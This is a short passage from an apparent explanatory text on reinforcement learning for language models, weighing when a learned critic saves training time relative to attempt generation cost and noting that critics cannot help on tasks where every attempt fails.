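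A critic is also more useful when attempts take a long time to generate, provided that it reduces the number needed. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generating attempts took 81.8% of the time when training an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, even with four times as many GPUs for generation as for updates. If a critic doubled the time spent on everything else, training on the same number of attempts would take 18% longer, so the critic would have to cut the number of attempts by about 15% to break even. When attempts are quick to generate, as in short mathematics problems, the critic takes up a larger share of the total time, which is harder to make up.

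A critic does not solve the problem of tasks that the model almost never completes. If every attempt fails, an accurate critic predicts zero throughout, so every advantage is zero, as it is with leave-one-out estimation. With or without a critic, developers then need to make more attempts, as CANOPY does, or provide easier tasks or partial credit.
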